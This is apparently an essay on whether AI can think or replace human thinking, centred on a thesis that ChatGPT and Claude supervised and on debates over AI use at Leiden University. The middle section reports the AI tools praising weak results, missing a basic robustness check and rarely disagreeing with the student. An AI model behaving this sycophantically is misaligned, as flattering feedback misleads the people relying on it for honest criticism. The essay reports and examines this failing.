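The best evidence that machines do more than find patterns in data comes from mathematics. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij (2025), in *Denken is meer dan we denken* ("Thinking is more than we think"), notes that the solution to a Sudoku is easy to check but can be hard to find. Many mathematical problems are like that, and Google DeepMind's FunSearch system uses this by having a language model propose solutions and a second program score them. Lin reports that together they have discovered new mathematical constructions.

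This fits another remark of Haring's, that people don't come up with very many ideas but machines do. But it doesn't show that AI can discover a theory of nature. A mathematical result is correct if it follows from the axioms, and a computer can check that with a proof-checking language such as Lean. A theory of nature also has to be true of the world. Several theories may fit the same measurements, and then scientists can only choose between them by making new measurements.

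Lin observes that AI search works best where a program can score or check each attempt, and less well where what counts as success is unclear or disputed. Another of his examples, AlphaEvolve, resembles the evolutionary programs Haring worked with in the 1990s, except that its changes come from a language model rather than chance. It rediscovered the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several.

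A theory of nature is harder to score. A program can measure how well a theory fits existing observations, but Kepler's pattern fits a table of planets nearly as well as Newton's explanation of that pattern does. To refute Haring, an AI system would have to propose a previously unknown cause for something in nature and use it to predict an observation that nobody had yet made.

### AI as a mirror

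Van Rooij and her colleague Olivia Guest also distinguish patterns from theories. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Guest points out that people made tables to predict the tides long before they knew the cause. The tables don't explain the tides, just as a program that predicts what people will say doesn't explain how they think.

In 2022, a TNO interviewer asked Haring whether AI might teach us something about our own creativity. He replied that we are mainly learning that we aren't that creative. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) warn against using AI to learn about ourselves in this way. They think that people who expect AI systems to reflect something deep about human thought end up with a distorted and impoverished picture of themselves.

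Van Rooij doesn't deny that thinking may be a form of computation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that she and her colleagues distinguish between describing thought as computation and recreating it in practice by scaling up machine learning. They argue that the second is out of reach, and offer a mathematical proof that treats human behaviour as pairs of situations and responses. They conclude that it would take an impossible amount of computation to learn from such pairs how to respond even somewhat better than chance.

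Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof by van Rooij and her colleagues. The proof lets the pairs of situations and responses follow almost any rule that a computer can generate examples of, including rules that nobody could learn from examples. Human behaviour has much more structure. A chess player's moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. Applied to photographs and labels, the same reasoning would show that computers can't learn to recognise images, which they can. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible, only that the proof doesn't rule it out.

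The warning about mirrors doesn't depend on the proof. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) gives a simpler reason for it. Two systems can produce similar language but work quite differently, so it is a mistake to infer from a fluent language model that people think like one. Haring's remark about creativity has a similar weakness. If a machine thinks up more recipes than a chef, we learn about the machine's output, but not how the chef thinks up a recipe. In Haring's own account, people also select the most interesting of the machine's ideas, and knowing which ideas to keep is surely part of being creative.

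Van Rooij can be too dismissive of the machines. She says "automated plagiarism" would be a better name than AI for systems like ChatGPT, but the charge is hard to apply to the new constructions that FunSearch found with the help of a language model. On human understanding, she and Haring are closer than his remark about creativity suggests. If drinking water is part of what water means to us, a program that has never drunk any reflects our minds poorly.

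## Whether thinking can be handed over to a machine

Haring doubts that machines understand things as people do, but in 2025 he let ChatGPT and Claude replace him as the supervisor of a master's thesis. The student, Yunshan (Alicia) Cai, was taking the media technology programme that he had founded.

In *First student fully supervised by AI*, Haring (2025) describes supervising Cai, a student who bites her nails and wanted to research the habit. In her first two weeks under his supervision, she made more progress than he had ever seen a student make. She told him that she discussed her research with ChatGPT all day long and that it had already helped her come up with ten possible topics. Haring began to doubt how much he was adding. He listed a supervisor's tasks and thought AI could take over a good part of them. He then suggested that AI supervise the rest of the project and that Cai study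 how well it did so.

According to Leiden University's *Experiment* (2025), the two needed approval from the Board of Examiners. The board's chair, Suzan Verberne, says only that the board knew of the plan in advance and that the thesis had to meet the same criteria as any other.

### How the experiment worked

Cai (2025) writes in *Supervised by the Machine* that she and Haring settled the research question and a general framework before 13 April 2025, when he stopped advising her on content. After that he followed her progress in a shared logbook, and either of them could end the experiment at any time. He also paid for a weekly lunch with a fellow student or lecturer, because many people find writing a thesis lonely. At the end of the summer, he and a second reader assessed the thesis, which earned an 8.5 out of 10.

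The thesis needed a technical project that the tools could give advice on, so Cai trained a program to tell from a photograph whether someone bites their nails. She had never done this kind of programming. She collected 367 pictures, labelled each one "bitten" or "not bitten", and tried two methods. The first used a neural network to trace the outline of the nail, and fixed rules would then judge its shape. The second trained a network to sort whole pictures into the two groups.

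Cai judged the tools on practical help, critical thinking and emotional support, criteria she adapted from an existing framework for supervision. She left out one of a supervisor's tasks, introducing the student to the research community, because AI can't do it. She admits that the omission may make the tools look better than they are.

### What the tools did well and badly

The tools were best at practical help, such as finding recent articles, explaining concepts, writing and correcting code, and improving Cai's English. In its best run, the second method labelled 89.7% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 79.4% for an earlier version. There were only about 70 test pictures, so the improvement amounts to roughly seven more correct labels, and Cai could not always repeat it. She also used those pictures to choose the program's settings, which tends to inflate the score. Even so,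 Cai, a beginner, had built a working program within a few months.

The AI tools were worst at criticism. For the first method, Cai measured how much the network's outlines overlapped with her hand-drawn ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The early scores were high, at about 0.86, and the AI praised them. She then thought of testing a network on pictures from a different collection, and the score fell to about 0.30. The tools had neither suggested this test nor warned her of the problem. They had also encouraged her to try both methods without assessing whether the first was feasible, and she eventually gave up the first because it took too much time.

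The tools corrected factual mistakes but rarely disagreed with Cai's plans. She thinks this is because companies train the tools to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Haring points out that a student can tell AI to act as a critic, though this takes discipline. It also takes some knowledge, because a beginner may not be able to tell good criticism from bad.

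Cai found the emotional support moderately good. She had two language models classify 473 exchanges from her more personal conversations with ChatGPT. One found that ChatGPT affirmed her feelings in 96% of them, and the other found 92%. They also detected a lot of hope and confidence, which she takes as indirect evidence that the conversations helped. In a margin note, Haring asks whether she means that ChatGPT provided the hope and confidence. The labels aren't enough to tell whether it did, because they don't show how she would have felt without the conversations.

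Planning went less well. Cai agreed to report to Claude every Tuesday but stopped after a few weeks. The logbook did more to keep her going, simply because she knew Haring was reading it. So he was still doing part of a supervisor's job, even though he gave her no advice.

### What one student can show

The experiment shows that a capable student can write a good thesis with very little human supervision, but not how much the AI helped. Haring proposed it because Cai was already doing exceptionally well, and Verberne says this kind of supervision requires a high-achieving, very independent student who can think critically. Cai might have done just as well with Haring or with no supervisor at all, and the experiment had no comparison group to test this.

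Cai was also judging her own supervision, and she acknowledges she had a stake in showing it could work. Haring devised the test and helped grade it. The second reader offers some protection against a generous grade, but not against a one-sided account of the supervision.

The failures are more informative, because a single case is enough to show that these tools could miss a basic check. Cai's criticism is also more believable because she had reason to want the experiment to succeed. Her criticism applies to the models she used, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before she finished. Haring says only that AI's knowledge is too superficial "at the moment".

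AI replaced the supervisor in this experiment, not the student, so the experiment is better evidence about handing over advice than about handing over a student's thinking. Cai still made the decisions, and detecting nail biting from pictures of nails was her own idea. Programming is the clearest case of AI doing work that she would otherwise have done. Haring doubts in a margin note whether that counts as supervision, since he couldn't have helped her with it himself. Cai concludes that AI was more than a tool but not yet a supervisor.

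### Reasoning and critical thinking

About 25 years before his September 2025 interview with Erasmus Magazine, Haring taught classes on how the internet would change our thinking. He told the magazine that the internet had made knowledge less important by making it available everywhere. "And now thinking is becoming less important too," he said.

Cai's experience casts some doubt on the first half of this comparison. She could look up anything about neural networks, but because she was new to the field, she found it hard to judge which of the two methods would suit her project. An experienced researcher might have seen the problem at once. People may need to memorise fewer facts, but they still need knowledge to judge the answers they get.

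When the interviewer asked whether critical thinking was becoming less important too, Haring said it was still relevant, but perhaps less so for certain reasoning tasks. He described critical thinking as more inquisitive and precise. He found it hard to say exactly how academic reflection differs from constructing a logical argument, but insisted that they are not the same.

One could say that constructing an argument means getting from given premises to a conclusion, while critical thinking includes doubting the premises and noticing what nobody has asked. Cai could learn from her tools what a high overlap score meant, but she was the one who wondered whether the score would hold for other pictures.

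The way Haring himself works blurs the line, though. When he writes, he asks AI for counterarguments and what he is overlooking, and he says it always gives him interesting ideas. Those are requests for critical thinking, so he can't mean that only people are capable of it. But he still decides to ask, and he judges whether an objection is any good.

Haring expects the human side of work to outlast the intellectual side. General practitioners told him they have three main tasks: making a first diagnosis, treating or referring the patient, and offering a listening ear. He thinks machines will increasingly handle the first two. Incentro's *Will AI replace all of us?* (2026), a report of a keynote he gave that March, adds that his own doctor sees the core of the job as setting aside fifteen minutes for someone.

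The two sides are harder to separate than the example suggests, because a doctor often learns what is wrong by listening. The experiment doesn't fit the prediction very well either. The tools were reasonably good at comforting Cai and worst at the most demanding intellectual task, criticising her work. On the human side, she mainly missed the pressure of having to answer to someone.

Haring could reply that comfort from a machine is worth less because nobody has given up any time to offer it. In the keynote, he similarly argued that a birthday card becomes worthless if an AI agent chooses, writes and sends it, because its value lay in someone taking the trouble. This is a good reason to expect that people will go on wanting other people's attention, but it doesn't show that they will always choose it over a machine that is available in the middle of the night.

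### A task or something a mind does

Haring asks whether we should still do all our own thinking or outsource some of it to a computer, "because it simply does it better". Here he treats thinking as a task with a result. If someone needs a diagnosis or a piece of code, it may not matter who or what worked it out.

But thinking is also an activity that changes the person who does it. Someone who hires a porter gets the suitcase upstairs but doesn't get any fitter. In the same way, a student who asks AI for an argument gets the argument, but not the practice of constructing one. So thinking can be handed over only in the first sense.

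Haring's remarks are consistent with his claim that machines don't understand things the way we do, since a program can solve a problem about water without ever having drunk any.

Together, however, the two views give a reason for caution. If a machine thinks without understanding the subject as a person would, and the student merely copies the result, nobody has gained a human understanding of the subject. Haring partly allows for this when he says that AI should not write an entire thesis, and that the defence quickly shows whether the student is truly the "owner" of the work. Ownership presumably means that the student can explain the argument and answer objections, which requires them to think for themselves.

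### Losing the practice

Many lecturers fear that students will never do that thinking. Wim van Anrooij, who chaired the examiners in Dutch studies at Leiden, says in *ChatGPT is here to stay* (van der Klok, 2024) that people who use ChatGPT are no longer thinking for themselves. Haring replies in the same article that forbidding ChatGPT would be "very foolish", and that students should ask themselves whether they want to learn or want a high grade.

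Verberne, who had chaired the examiners during Cai's experiment, is also worried. In *The fraudster is hiding in your pocket* (Bongers, Boshuizen and van Loosbroek, 2026), she says of students, "They don't learn if they don't do it themselves." In the same piece, a master's student who often uses Claude said that he had become a somewhat lazy reader. He could still find the main points of a text, but he wasn't getting any better at it.

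Haring told Erasmus Magazine that he thinks it likely that students are learning less well to think for themselves. He said a ban on AI would not help, because students will use it at home anyway. He hopes for a tool made for education that guides students without spoon-feeding them, and suggests that they might write by hand at the start of a degree and use more AI later.

He compares this with arithmetic. Children learn to do sums before they get a calculator, and although people are worse at mental arithmetic than they were a hundred years ago, nobody concludes that schools should ban calculators. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The calculator analogy* that decades of research found no general loss of mathematical skill among pupils who used calculators in class. This is even more reassuring than Haring's comparison, which accepts that mental arithmetic has declined.

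But they also explain why the comparison with a calculator is limited. When friends split a bill, a calculator can add and divide, but someone still has to work out which numbers to add and why to divide. A language model can work that out too, and then explain the answer, so a student who uses one can skip thinking about the problem as well as doing the sums.

How students use the models seems to matter a lot. Voinea and colleagues cite a study in which students who revised AI drafts showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote on their own. They also cite four reviews that found mostly positive effects on learning, though most of the experiments were short and had no follow-up. So Van Anrooij's claim is too sweeping, but we don't yet know whether students lose skills over several years of use.

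### The call for a ban

In *Open Letter*, Guest, van Rooij and colleagues (2025) object more fundamentally that academic training is meant to develop the skills for dealing with new problems, not to solve problems as quickly as possible. On this view, getting an answer efficiently can defeat the purpose of the exercise. They call on universities to ban AI use for student assignments. They also write that AI use has been shown to hinder learning, but this is too strong given the reviews that Voinea and colleagues cite.

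Haring called such a ban "completely nonsensical". He is probably right that universities can't enforce one on work done at home. Alexandre Afonso, who chairs the examiners in public administration at Leiden, told Bongers and colleagues that a large proportion of AI use goes undetected. But the letter compares AI with essay mills, which write students' essays for money, and universities forbid those even though they don't catch every customer. Even when a rule can't be fully enforced, honest students can learn from it what an assignment is for.

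In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues also reject the idea that we must embrace the future, which bears on Haring's remark that ChatGPT is here to stay. The remark may be true and a reason to plan for AI, but it doesn't show that using AI is good for students. His birthday card example even supports his critics, because if the value of an exercise lies in the student's having done it, automating it makes it worthless.

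### Writing as thinking

Haring met another objection when he gave the keynote at a symposium of Leiden's humanities faculty in February 2026. He suggested that in experimental research, AI could perhaps do most of the reporting. Leiden University's *Discussing the role of AI in education* counters that in the humanities, writing is sometimes the most important part of the research. A historian may discover what she thinks about a set of letters only by trying to put it into words, so if AI writes the text, it replaces part of her research.

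The fields differ only in degree, because a scientist who writes up an experiment also has to work out what the results show. Cai found that AI-written literature reviews made many judgements but cited few studies to support them. She thought that students who relied on such reviews might miss the understanding that comes from writing one.

Haring had already accepted part of this objection in 2025. He said that writing forces people to think carefully, but that it isn't equally meaningful for everyone. One of his students, who was interested in street litter, often cycled around photographing it, and he says she learned more from that than from writing. Her case shows that people can think something through without writing, but she did the cycling and looking herself, and she would have learned much less from asking a computer for pictures of litter.
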